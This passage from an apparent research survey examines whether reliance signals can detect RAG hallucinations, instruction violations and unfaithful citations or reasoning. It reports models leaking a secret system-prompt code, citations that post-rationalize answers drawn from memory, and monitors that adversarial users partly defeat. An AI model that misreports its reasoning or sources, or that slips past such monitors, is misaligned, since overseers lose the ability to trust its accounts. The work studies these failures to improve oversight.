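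They then used the same small model to check answers written by GPT-4.1-mini, whose internals they could not access. The small model reads the documents and the finished answer, and the classifier uses its activations to classify the answer. This caught 94% of the answers labelled unfaithful, and 63% of its flags were correct. F1, which combines the two measures, was 75%, about the same as on Qwen3-0.6B's own answers. GPT-5, asked directly whether the answers were faithful, caught 66%, but 92% of its flags were correct. The labels came from other language models, so these figures partly measure agreement with those models. Yeh and colleagues likewise found that LUMINA often worked about as well when one model read another's responses, including those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

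This makes the method usable with closed models, but it changes what the score means. The score now measures how well the finished answer fits the documents, based on the activations of Qwen3-0.6B. Those activations can't be used to tell whether GPT-4.1-mini took a figure from the report or from memory, because they would be the same if a person had typed the answer.

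## When does low reliance on the context give a wrong verdict?

Some of these detectors' errors come from noisy measurement, and better methods could reduce them. Others would remain even with perfect measurement, because an output can rely on its context and still be unfaithful, or ignore it and be faithful. How much this matters depends on how closely reliance and faithfulness correlate in practice, and the evidence on that is mixed.

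### Reliance in models that read images

Some of the best evidence for a link comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In October 2026, Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured how much such models rely on a cue, meaning a feature of the image that can suggest a wrong answer. They edited 100 labelled photographs. To measure reliance on the scene, they erased an object, such as a mouse beside a keyboard, and asked the model whether it was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited image. Then

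reliance = P(wrong answer | misleading cue) − P(wrong answer | control)

If a model wrongly answers "yes" with an average probability of 0.40 for erased objects and 0.05 for unrelated ones, its reliance is the difference, 0.35. Reliance on text was measured by pasting in a word for an absent object and comparing the result with that for a word for an object that was present.

They designed the score on 18 open models and held out 12 others, nine of which they report separately. They then checked whether reliance predicted failures on three other sets of images. SCAM has photographs of objects with a misleading word on a physical sticker, DASH-B has web images selected because they make models hallucinate, and the COCO set has ordinary photographs with questions about objects that the scene suggests but that aren't there. The table gives rank correlations between reliance and failure, where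 1 means the models rank in the same order on both. Answer bias is a model's general tendency to say "yes".

| Images | Models | Reliance | Reliance, with answer bias held fixed | Answer bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAM stickers | All 30 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| SCAM stickers | 9 held out | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| DASH-B | All 30 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| DASH-B | 9 held out | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
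| COCO | 18 used in design | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The sticker result is the most convincing because Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions before the held-out models answered any test question. But there were only nine models, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.00. On DASH-B, the held-out models' answer bias accounts for the whole correlation. The COCO result has no held-out models, and five of six existing methods that use the models' answers to the test questions predicted the failures better.

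The scene test fits the hypothesis fairly well. A model that reports the erased mouse is relying on what it learned in training about what desks usually have on them, rather than on what the picture shows. The sticker test fits less well because the misleading word is part of the input, and the models fail by relying on it too much. The kind of cue matters too. When Mohammad and Younis measured reliance on pasted sentences denying that an object was present, the correlation with sticker failures was −0.50. A single figure for how much a model relies on its input would not have shown this difference.

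The study also ranks models rather than single outputs. Each model gets one reliance value per cue, the same for right and wrong answers. The correlation was weaker for individual objects than for averages over objects. An operator could use such a value to choose a model, but not to decide which of its answers to check.

### Correct citations and the feed-forward layers

Detectors such as ReDeEP treat a strong contribution from the feed-forward layers as a warning sign of prior reliance. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues reported the opposite for citations in *FACTUM* (January 2026). They had models write long reports with a source number after each statement, and examined each model's internals as it wrote the number, such as the "1" in "[Source: 1]".

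In each layer, let a be the vector that attention adds to the residual stream and f the one that the feed-forward layer adds. FACTUM computes four scores:

- **Contextual alignment** is the cosine similarity between the final-layer vector at the citation and an average of the final-layer vectors of the document tokens, weighted by attention. A high value means that the citation resembles the text the model attended to.
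- **Attention sink usage** is the share of a head's attention that goes to the first token of the input. Dassen and colleagues suggest that models use this token to help combine information from a long context.
- **Parametric force** is ‖f‖, the length of the feed-forward layer's vector.
- **Pathway alignment** is a·f / (‖a‖ ‖f‖), the cosine similarity between the two added vectors.

Suppose a = (3, 0). If f = (4, 0), the force is 4 and the alignment is 1, so the feed-forward layer pushes in the same direction as attention. If f = (0, 4), the force is still 4 but the alignment is 0. If f = (−4, 0), the alignment is −1, so the feed-forward layer pushes in the opposite direction to what attention has just added.

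The data came from NeuCLIR 2024, a report-writing task, with up to 15 documents per report. Llama-3.2-3B produced 208 correct and 93 false citations, and Llama-3.1-8B produced 465 correct and 107 false ones. A larger Llama model labelled the citations, and its labels agreed substantially with two human assessors' labels on a sample of 100. Each score has a value for every layer, and some have one for every attention head, so the researchers condensed each score into a single feature and trained small classifiers on the four features.

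With logistic regression, FACTUM reached an AUROC of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.74 for the larger. Logistic regression on ReDeEP's two scores reached 0.67 and 0.54. LN-Entropy, which needs no training, reached 0.64 and 0.67. For the larger model, FACTUM caught 69% of false citations, but only a third of its flags were correct.

In both models, parametric force and attention sink usage were higher for correct citations than for false ones. Dassen and colleagues argue that the feed-forward layers confirm what the model has read, and that false citations occur when reading and recall are poorly coordinated. In their example, a model correctly gives an adult dose of 100 mg but cites a document that says 10 mg. Parametric force is high here too, but contextual alignment is low, so they conclude that the model wrote the dose from memory and attached the wrong source. On this account, strong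 recall is harmful only when the documents don't support it.

The coordination account is less well supported than the finding about force. In the 3B model, the two pathways were more aligned for correct citations. In the 8B model, they were less aligned for correct citations when measured using logistic regression, but more aligned when measured using the other two classifiers. Dassen and colleagues emphasize the logistic regression result because that detector was the most accurate, and propose that larger models use the two pathways for different information. But if either high or low alignment can mark a correct citation, the account is hard to test with two models.

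The force result also has a simpler reading. A model can't have learned in training which document would be number 1 in this particular prompt, so when it writes that number, its feed-forward layers must be at least partly processing what attention has fetched from the context. If so, FACTUM shows that feed-forward activity is a poor measure of prior reliance, at least at these tokens, and doesn't show that relying on the prior is good for citations. ReDeEP's finding could still hold for ordinary words, because it measured how much the late layers changed the predicted word, not how large their contribution was. Under either reading, an operator can't assume that strong feed-forward activity is a bad sign.

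### Attention patterns differ between models

Attention, the usual measure of input reliance, has a similar problem. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (September 2026), Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues treated attention as a network in which tokens are points and attention weights are links. They looked for bottlenecks, where information from many tokens has to pass through a few links, and compared right and wrong answers from four models.

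When the answer was wrong, attention in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B was more spread out over earlier tokens, and tokens mostly attended less to themselves. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the spread barely changed, but tokens attended more to themselves. All four models showed signs of a bottleneck in the last layer. Jalilifard and colleagues conclude that simplified attention properties are not enough to characterize hallucination, because a rule such as "scattered attention means a wrong answer" would work for only some models.

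A classifier trained separately for each model can learn which pattern to look for. The paper's classifier used the spread and entropy of attention in every head. It reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.85 and beat both rival methods in 13 of 16 comparisons. Much simpler inputs did nearly as well. With one number per head, the AUROC for Llama on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 0.83, compared with 0.85 with all the features. So the main obstacle seems to be the need to relearn the signal for each model, more than a lack of information in attention.

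The results are only indirectly relevant to RAG because the models answered general-knowledge questions without documents. The wrong answers were therefore factual errors, and the only context was the prompt and the model's own earlier words. Jalilifard and colleagues say that their features can't distinguish a failure to pass information along from a lack of knowledge.

### Six causes of error

A monitor that flags any output with low input reliance and high prior reliance can give a wrong verdict in at least six ways, even if it measures reliance correctly. Some of these verdicts are wrong about faithfulness, while others are a problem only for a user who wants to know whether the answer is true.

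| Error | Cause | Wrong about | Ruled out if the context is relevant, correct and sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Memory and context agree | Faithfulness | No |
| False alarm | The task needs background knowledge | Faithfulness, unless the instructions forbid outside knowledge | No |
| False alarm | The context is irrelevant, and the model says so | Faithfulness | Yes |
| False alarm | The context is wrong, and the model answers correctly from memory | Truth only | Yes |
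| Miss | The model uses a passage but misreads it | Faithfulness | No |
| Miss | The model repeats a false document | Truth only | Yes |

### False alarms

**Memory and context agree.** This is case (a) of the warranty example, where the document gives two years and the model would have said two years anyway. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how often this might happen. Its benchmark from October 2026, PFaithBench, has 3,344 questions, each with two nearly identical contexts. In one example, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient context mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient one stops after "education". A faithful model should answer 1852 when given the first context and "I don't know" when given the second.

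Zhang, Peng and colleagues ran 39 models, counting reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately, and told each to use only the context. Thirty-five more often answered without sufficient evidence than refused when they had it. When averaged by model family, the models answered 15% to 60% of the questions with insufficient contexts, and answered 5.8% to 14.7% of those questions correctly. The researchers call these correct answers internal knowledge leakage. In every family, most of the unsupported answers were wrong.

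A flag on an answer leaked from memory is justified if the context lacks the fact, because the model was told to use only the context. But the model may give the same answer with equally low reliance when the context does contain the fact, and then the flag is a false alarm. The leakage rates probably understate how often such false alarms could happen, because they include questions whose expected answer is deliberately false, which the model can't produce from memory, and leave out cases in which the model knew the answer but obeyed the instruction to abstain.

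A training experiment shows how large the hidden part might be. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on questions with sufficient contexts, and it then answered nearly every question. When the context was insufficient, it correctly answered 53% of the questions that need several facts, 30% of those from a set about real-world facts and 13% of those from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Chance and leftover clues explain little of the 30%, because the model gave the expected answer to only 2% of the questions from the same source whose expected answers were false. Some of the 53% is probably guesswork, since that set includes questions that ask the model to compare two things.

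**The task needs background knowledge.** If the document gives the warranty as 36 months and the customer asks for it in years, the model has to use the fact that a year has 12 months. Removing the document would change the answer, so a counterfactual score would pass it. A detector that also counts signs of internal processing against the answer, as LUMINA and DarkLens do, could flag it. Whether such knowledge is allowed depends on the instructions. Few users would object to converting months to years, but some would object if the model used its own medical knowledge to interpret a leaflet.

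**The context is irrelevant.** If the search returns only delivery terms and the question is about something else, the right reply is that the documents don't cover it. The model would probably say much the same with random documents, so its measured input reliance would be low. A mistaken refusal can score just as low, so the score can't separate the two. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT-5-mini found facts in texts that filled its context window. When the prompt told the model to say so if the answer was not in the text, the share of questions on which it avoided making things up rose from 73% to 90%. But the share of stated facts it found fell from 89% to 72%, largely because it refused to answer.

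**The context is wrong.** If a model ignores a misprint and gives the right figure from memory, its answer is unfaithful to the document, so a faithfulness monitor should flag it. But a user who wants the truth would not want it flagged. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains models to resist misleading passages and measures success partly by the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the context. On passages known to be wrong, lower divergence counts as better. A monitor that flags low divergence would therefore flag the behaviour this method trains for.

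### Misses

**The model misreads a passage.** The re-annotation of RAGTruth attributed far more of the newly found errors to numbers, logic and overgeneralization than to prior knowledge. Long contexts produce similar failures. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili planted invented facts about the characters in Balzac's novels, so that models could not answer from memory. Some of their questions only required repeating a fact, while others required drawing a conclusion from it. The next table gives each model's accuracy with the ordinary prompt when the text filled its context window.

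| Model | Context window (tokens) | Repeating a fact | Drawing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 98% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% | 88% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 68% | 48% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99% | 92% |

Claude-4.5-haiku's 20-point gap suggests that it sometimes found a fact and then reasoned from it badly. A reliance score would tend to pass such an answer. If the model overlooked the fact and guessed, the score would be more likely to catch the error. These models are from 2025, and two of the four made few errors on either kind of question, so the number of reasoning errors the score misses will depend heavily on the model.

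**The model repeats a false document.** The output is faithful and a faithfulness monitor is right to pass it, but the user gets a false answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) measures this with the parametric override rate, which is the share of the questions a model answers correctly by itself that it gets wrong once it has the retrieved text. If a model answers 80 questions correctly by itself and misses 20 of them when given misleading documents, the rate is 25%. All 20 wrong answers could have high input reliance. A second measure, confidence inflation, shows whether misleading text also makes the wrong answers more assertive. If it does, the user gets no warning from the tone either.

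### Can a monitor know that the condition holds?

Yeh and colleagues state the hypothesis only for documents that are relevant to the question and contain correct and sufficient information. That condition rules out three of the six causes but leaves the other three. They also report that LUMINA stays robust when they relax their assumptions about retrieval quality. But an operator could not tell from a similar overall AUROC whether a particular flag came from an ignored document or from one that contained nothing useful.

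*RAGognizer* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned with a built-in hallucination detector. The detector's AUROC was 0.94 when the context contradicted what the model had learned, but 0.69 when there was no context. Tests based on knowledge conflicts may therefore overstate how well a detector works in ordinary use, where the search sometimes returns nothing helpful.

To apply the condition at runtime, a monitor would first have to judge whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. A relevance score from the search engine is not enough, because a page about the right product may still omit the warranty. A prompt in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which "a diligent reader" must be able to derive a definitive answer from the documents. *SURE-RAG* (2026) treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages, since two passages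 together may answer a question that neither answers alone.

Automatic judges can apply this standard moderately well. On HotpotQA, the judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) accepted 6.4% of insufficient contexts and rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. If half of all contexts were sufficient, about 91% of those it accepted would be. A monitor that scored reliance only on accepted contexts would then rarely apply the hypothesis to insufficient contexts, but it would also skip almost a third of the sufficient ones.

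The model's own activations may also indicate whether the context is sufficient. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (August 2026) trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The classifier sorted contexts into sufficient, insufficient and conflicting. Its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models, where guessing gives 0.33. Prompting the models to classify the contexts themselves mostly gave results near chance, and only gpt-oss-20b did as well as the classifier. A model's activations may therefore encode that the evidence is missing even when the model answers anyway, which would fit the PFaithBench results.

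The test was easier than real use in one respect, because each question came with five documents and the insufficient sets left out the one with the answer. The classifier could have succeeded partly by detecting that no document was about the question, which is closer to judging relevance than sufficiency. PFaithBench's contexts, which differ by a few words, would be a harder test. Huq and colleagues also replaced real names with fictitious ones to keep memory out of the experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would behave when the model has memorized the answer.

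Training data can mislead such judges as well. *SURE-RAG* warns that artificial benchmarks may contain shortcuts, such as differences in length or wording between sufficient and insufficient examples. For example, Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with sufficient contexts from multi-fact questions and insufficient ones from single-fact questions, and the model learned to go by the type of question. It then answered 63% of the multi-fact questions that it should have declined, and declined 62% of the single-fact questions that it could have answered.

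Correctness is harder to check than sufficiency. A page with the wrong warranty period is both relevant and sufficient, and it may look normal. Huq and colleagues' classifier can detect a conflict if a second document gives a different period. If the search returns only the false page, the monitor would need a source outside the context to find the error.

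## Can the signal show that a model is ignoring its instructions?

Instructions are part of the context, so an operator can test them in the same way as documents. Most commercial assistants start from a system prompt, in which the developer sets rules such as which language to use. The operator can run the model over a finished answer with and without a rule and compare the probabilities. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) defines a score that is the same as PMI, except that the second run uses an altered rule instead of none.

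Another option is to remove something from the prompt, generate new answers and see whether they change. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) does this for pieces of supplied information. By its definition, information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence. This is a serious limitation for instructions, because a developer usually cares whether the model obeyed a rule, whatever the reason.

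### Influence is not obedience

Suppose the shop's assistant has two rules, "Answer only in English" and "Do not mention the price". The table gives invented probabilities for what the model did, with and without the relevant rule.

| Situation | What the model did | Probability without the rule | Probability with it | Score (nats) | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer writes in English | Answered in English | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes |
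| The customer writes in French | Answered in English | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | Yes |
| The customer writes in French | Answered in French | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.46 | No |
| The customer writes in French, late in a long chat | Answered in French | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | No |
| The customer asks about a product | Mentioned the price | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 | No |

The score works in the second and third rows. But the first row, where the model would have obeyed anyway, gets almost the same score as the fourth, where the model ignored the rule. In the last row, the rule made the forbidden behaviour more likely, so the violation scores as if the model had relied on its instructions.

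A model can also break a rule that has a large effect on its answer. For example, a 50-word limit might shorten an answer from 200 words to 80, which is still too long. An answer that would have been 40 words anyway satisfies the limit even though the limit had no effect on it.

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) points out that influence is visible only when something competes with the instruction, so it gives the model two conflicting directives. A developer could likewise test the English rule with French questions before release. This test would show whether the rule can work, but not whether the model followed it in a particular conversation.

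### When naming a word makes it more likely

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) described an early version of this problem, in which telling a model to avoid a topic made it more likely to mention it. Rana (2026) measured how often this happens with single words in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is", with and without a rule against using the expected word. With the rule, the model still gave the forbidden word as its top answer for 624 prompts. The next table shows how much the rule changed the word's probability on average.

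| Word's probability without the rule | Change when the model obeyed | Change when it disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | −0.90 | −0.19 |
| Below 0.2 | −0.02 | +0.41 |

When the forbidden word was already unlikely, the rule barely changed its probability in answers that followed the rule, but raised it a lot in answers that broke it. Half of all the answers that followed the rule were in this group. Across all prompts, the rule raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

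These figures allow a rough test of low influence as an alarm. If a monitor flagged every prompt where the rule lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.1 or less, it would flag 60% of the failures but also 46% of the successes. About 30% of its flags would be correct, compared with 25% if it flagged prompts at random. Attention was no better as an alarm, since the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

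This result came from one small model giving one-word answers, and an operator could catch every such violation by searching the answer for the forbidden word. The backfire effect also varies between models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts, comparing prompts that said "do not mention X" with matched versions that didn't. Most models showed the effect, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

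Instructions can also affect parts of the answer unrelated to obedience. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved and added five constraints that its solution already satisfied, such as on length or method. The model could have given the same solution again, but it often got the problem wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91% of the problems again, and many models with 30 to 70 billion parameters solved 65% to 85%. Longer wording explains part of the loss. In a control, six smaller models solved 93% to 98% of the maths problems again when given a longer version of them, and 87% to 91% when given the constraints. An influence score could therefore be high even though the model had already met the constraints before it was given them.

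### Instructions in long conversations

A system prompt shares the model's attention with all the text that follows it. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would get half of it after 50 more tokens and 1% after 4,950. Real attention is uneven, but *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that the system prompt's share in LLaMA2-7B also fell over a conversation, while the model drifted from its instructions. According to the paper, this timing suggests a causal link but doesn't prove one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that several later studies also found that compliance falls as conversations grow longer.

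The prompt's effect on word probabilities fades too. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems on 1,089 topics. They then ran the model over each poem again with a prompt asking it to rate the poem instead of write it. The changed prompt shifted the token probabilities most at the start, and the fitted difference halved about every 84 tokens. But in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference stayed well above the effect of rewording the request.

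In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) looked for the same fading inside the model. He placed the same human-written text after two different prompts and measured how far apart the hidden states were after t tokens. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to about a quarter. Xiang also proved that, under some assumptions about the architecture, the prompt's influence eventually vanishes if the text after it stays fixed. We can infer little from the proof about conversations of ordinary length, and the largest model he measured had about 1.5 billion parameters.

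Low influence late in a conversation does not imply disobedience, though. When the models wrote freely, a classifier that saw only a short stretch of their text could identify the prompt's language 81% to 84% of the time after 512 tokens, compared with 50% by guessing. As with documents, the text already written preserves the prompt's effect, so removing "Answer in French" late in a long, obedient answer would hardly change the next word and could cause a false alarm. Scores for the first few tokens should be more informative, since the rule sets the language there.

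Fading attention can still contribute to real failures. When Xiang moderately increased Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's attention to the system prompt "answer only in French", the share of its long answers that were entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. A similar increase in a larger version of the model made it write about the instruction itself much more often.

Written reasoning also puts text between an instruction and the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that asking models to reason first reduced their attention to the constraints while they wrote the answer. On IFEval, a set of instructions that software can check, 13 of 14 models satisfied fewer constraints when they reasoned first. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning helped. Qi and colleagues found more attention to the constraints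 in failed answers than in successful ones, but they counted wrong solutions as failures rather than broken constraints. The findings therefore don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to choose a level of attention that should count as a warning.

### Predicting obedience before the answer

A model's hidden state can show which of two conflicting instructions it will follow. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user message asking for plain prose. Without a conflict, every model followed its instructions at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant model.

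Like Huq and colleagues, they trained simple classifiers on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The best one predicted the outcome for Llama-3.1-8B with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which is the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style already reached 0.80, so the hidden state added 17 points. The gains were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. All the instructions concerned things like format and style, and we don't yet know whether the signal also works for rules about meaning or safety.

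Such a classifier predicts obedience directly, but doesn't measure how much the instruction influenced the answer. It also needs labelled examples of both obedience and disobedience. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to ablation, testing whether an instruction had more effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed the instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt, but Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often.

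Predictions in other settings have been weaker. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that a prompt's perplexity, or how unexpected its wording was to the model, predicted whether the model would follow it barely better than chance. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used classifiers to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of a recipe. The best classifier reached 83.8% accuracy, 6.4 points above the baseline, but asking the model was more accurate.

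### Scoring a whole system prompt

Some researchers have tried to measure the influence of an entire system prompt. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares each layer's activations with and without the prompt and reports the share of layers where the similarity falls below 0.95. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) measures how much of the variation in outputs depends on the choice of prompt. The average was 24.4%, but it ranged from 1.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Most MMLU questions have one standard answer under any prompt, so the low figure there doesn't mean that the models disobeyed their prompts.

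*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) amplifies the effect of a system prompt during generation, much as context-aware decoding does for a document. Moderate amplification made the model follow the prompt better, but strong amplification often reduced accuracy.

There is much less evidence that instruction reliance works as an alarm than that document reliance does. Document-reliance detectors such as ReDeEP and LUMINA have been tested on human-labeled answers, though some of their published AUROCs are modest. None of these instruction studies tests whether a low influence score can identify answers that broke a rule in ordinary conversations. Rana's data come closest, and in them low influence was a poor alarm.

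### Where instruction hierarchies break

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, June 2026) studied disobedience without measuring influence. An instruction hierarchy sets which instruction takes precedence in a conflict. In theirs, the system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user, earlier conversation and tool results. Kariyappa and Suh tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system rule and a conflicting user request. For each number of exchanges, they used 541 conflicts over checkable rules, such as word counts, and 1,860 over safety rules, such as keeping a code secret.

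When a model broke the hierarchy, another model read its written reasoning and assigned the failure to one of three stages:

- **Identification:** the reasoning missed or misstated a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning found the instructions but gave precedence to the wrong one.
- **Realization:** the reasoning reached the right decision, but the answer did not carry it out.

Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer. On checkable rules, Qwen3.6 mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two instructions were adjacent, but increasingly missed the system rule as the distance between them grew. Claude's safety failures were mainly in realization. In one, the system prompt contained the secret code "noragrets" and the user asked for pseudocode describing the instructions. The model's reasoning included the rule that the code must not appear, but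 the pseudocode contained it anyway.

In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user eventually asked it to rewrite an answer in French. Compliance with this rule fell from 61.7% after one inserted exchange to 0% after eight. Yet when asked directly, the model detected both the conflict and the violation with nearly perfect accuracy.

Kariyappa and Suh built two monitors on this ability. The input monitor is a second run of the model that checks the latest message for conflicts while the first run is answering. If it finds one, the software discards the answer and restarts with a warning. The output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite any draft that breaks a rule. The output monitor cut violations of checkable rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. A fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy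 also cut them sharply, so detection accounts for only part of the reduction.

Both monitors detected 89% to nearly 100% of the conflicts over checkable rules and 74% to 96% of those over safety rules. Unnecessary warnings were rare with Gemma and GPT-5.3, but with Claude the output monitor gave them on 14% of harmless requests with checkable rules and 21% of those with safety rules. With Gemma, the input monitor increased the median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%. The monitors did less well against an attacker that kept revising its message, with the input monitor reducing successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor detected almost all the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite the warning.

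The monitors compare the rule with the request or the answer, while an influence score compares the answer with what the model would have written without the rule. The score would probably be near zero both for the French answer after eight exchanges and for an English answer to an English question. A monitor that reads the text can tell the two answers apart. The leaked code is a harder case for an influence score. The model could hardly have written "noragrets" without the system prompt, so the leak would look like very strong reliance on the instructions.

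Written reasoning can also hide a rule's influence. If the reasoning restates the rule, removing only the original rule may barely change the answer's probability. Removing the reasoning as well would also remove the steps that led to the rest of the answer.

An influence score can still show whether a rule has any effect, which a check of the answer cannot. If a developer tests the rule to answer in English on many French questions and finds scores near zero, the rule probably isn't working, even if the model happened to answer some of them in English.

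## Do a model's own citations and written reasoning show what it relied on?

Measuring reliance takes extra runs, white-box access or both, but many systems already produce some account of how they reached an answer. A RAG assistant can put a source number after each sentence, and a reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers. If these accounts were accurate, an overseer could read them instead of measuring reliance.

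### Citations that support a claim the model already had

As in the earlier Canberra example, a cited document can support a claim without having had any effect on it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. If a model answers from its training and then finds a matching document to cite, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. The answer looks exactly like one that came from the document, so a checker that compares the claim with its source will pass it. FACTUM's detector wouldn't help either, because it looks for citations that fail to support their claims.

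To test for post-rationalization, the experimenters used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then appended a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked again. A bare phrase gives no reason to cite a document, so they took a new citation to that document as a sign that the model was matching words. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it was relevant but had not been cited before, 55% when it had been cited for other information, and 12% when it was a random document.

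Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they summarize it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation when it reappeared in the new answer, not how often ordinary citations point to documents the model never used. A citation that moves also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the answer in the right passage and then chosen the source number by matching words. Either way, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

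The result dates from December 2024 and concerns one model. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from 2024. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article was still in its context.

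Khan and Bhuyan found that the citation followed the planted words less often than in the original study. It did so for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions from RAGTruth, which uses web text. These lower rates don't show that models have improved, because Khan and Bhuyan also changed the prompt and counted every claim, including those where the planted words did not reappear.

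The experimenters also ran a control without planted words, which matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. When they counted any citation to such a document, the model appeared to follow the planted words 79% to 90% of the time. But it cited those documents 100% of the time without the planted words, because the experimenters had chosen documents it already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the rate with planted words was 11% to 20%.

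Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model did no better. Their training rewarded correct answers but not citing the right passage. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. One agent, R-Search, was slightly worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%).

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may just be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are in it. They did not check by hand how often this explains the citations. Evidence from inside a model favours word matching, though. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) identified the attention heads and feed-forward layers that determine whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attaches a citation. The decision relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether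 the answer and the document mention the same entity.

Editing the document, as in the warranty example, tests more directly where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value everywhere in the passages, including their titles, and generates the answer again. An answer with the new value counts as coming from the passages, and one with the old value as coming from memory. Answers that give both values or neither are discarded. The test works only for claims with a value to replace. It also takes a second run, so an overseer who uses it is measuring reliance, not just reading citations.

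### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Experiments on written reasoning, or chain of thought, usually plant a hint. The experimenter asks a question once without the hint and once with it, for example by adding "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". Let a₀ be the answer without the hint and a₁ the answer with it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, define reliance on the hint as

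Y = 1 if a₁ ≠ a₀ and a₁ = the hinted answer; otherwise Y = 0

An answer that matches the hint does not count if the model would have given it anyway. A monitor has to predict Y from the hinted run alone, as it would in ordinary use.

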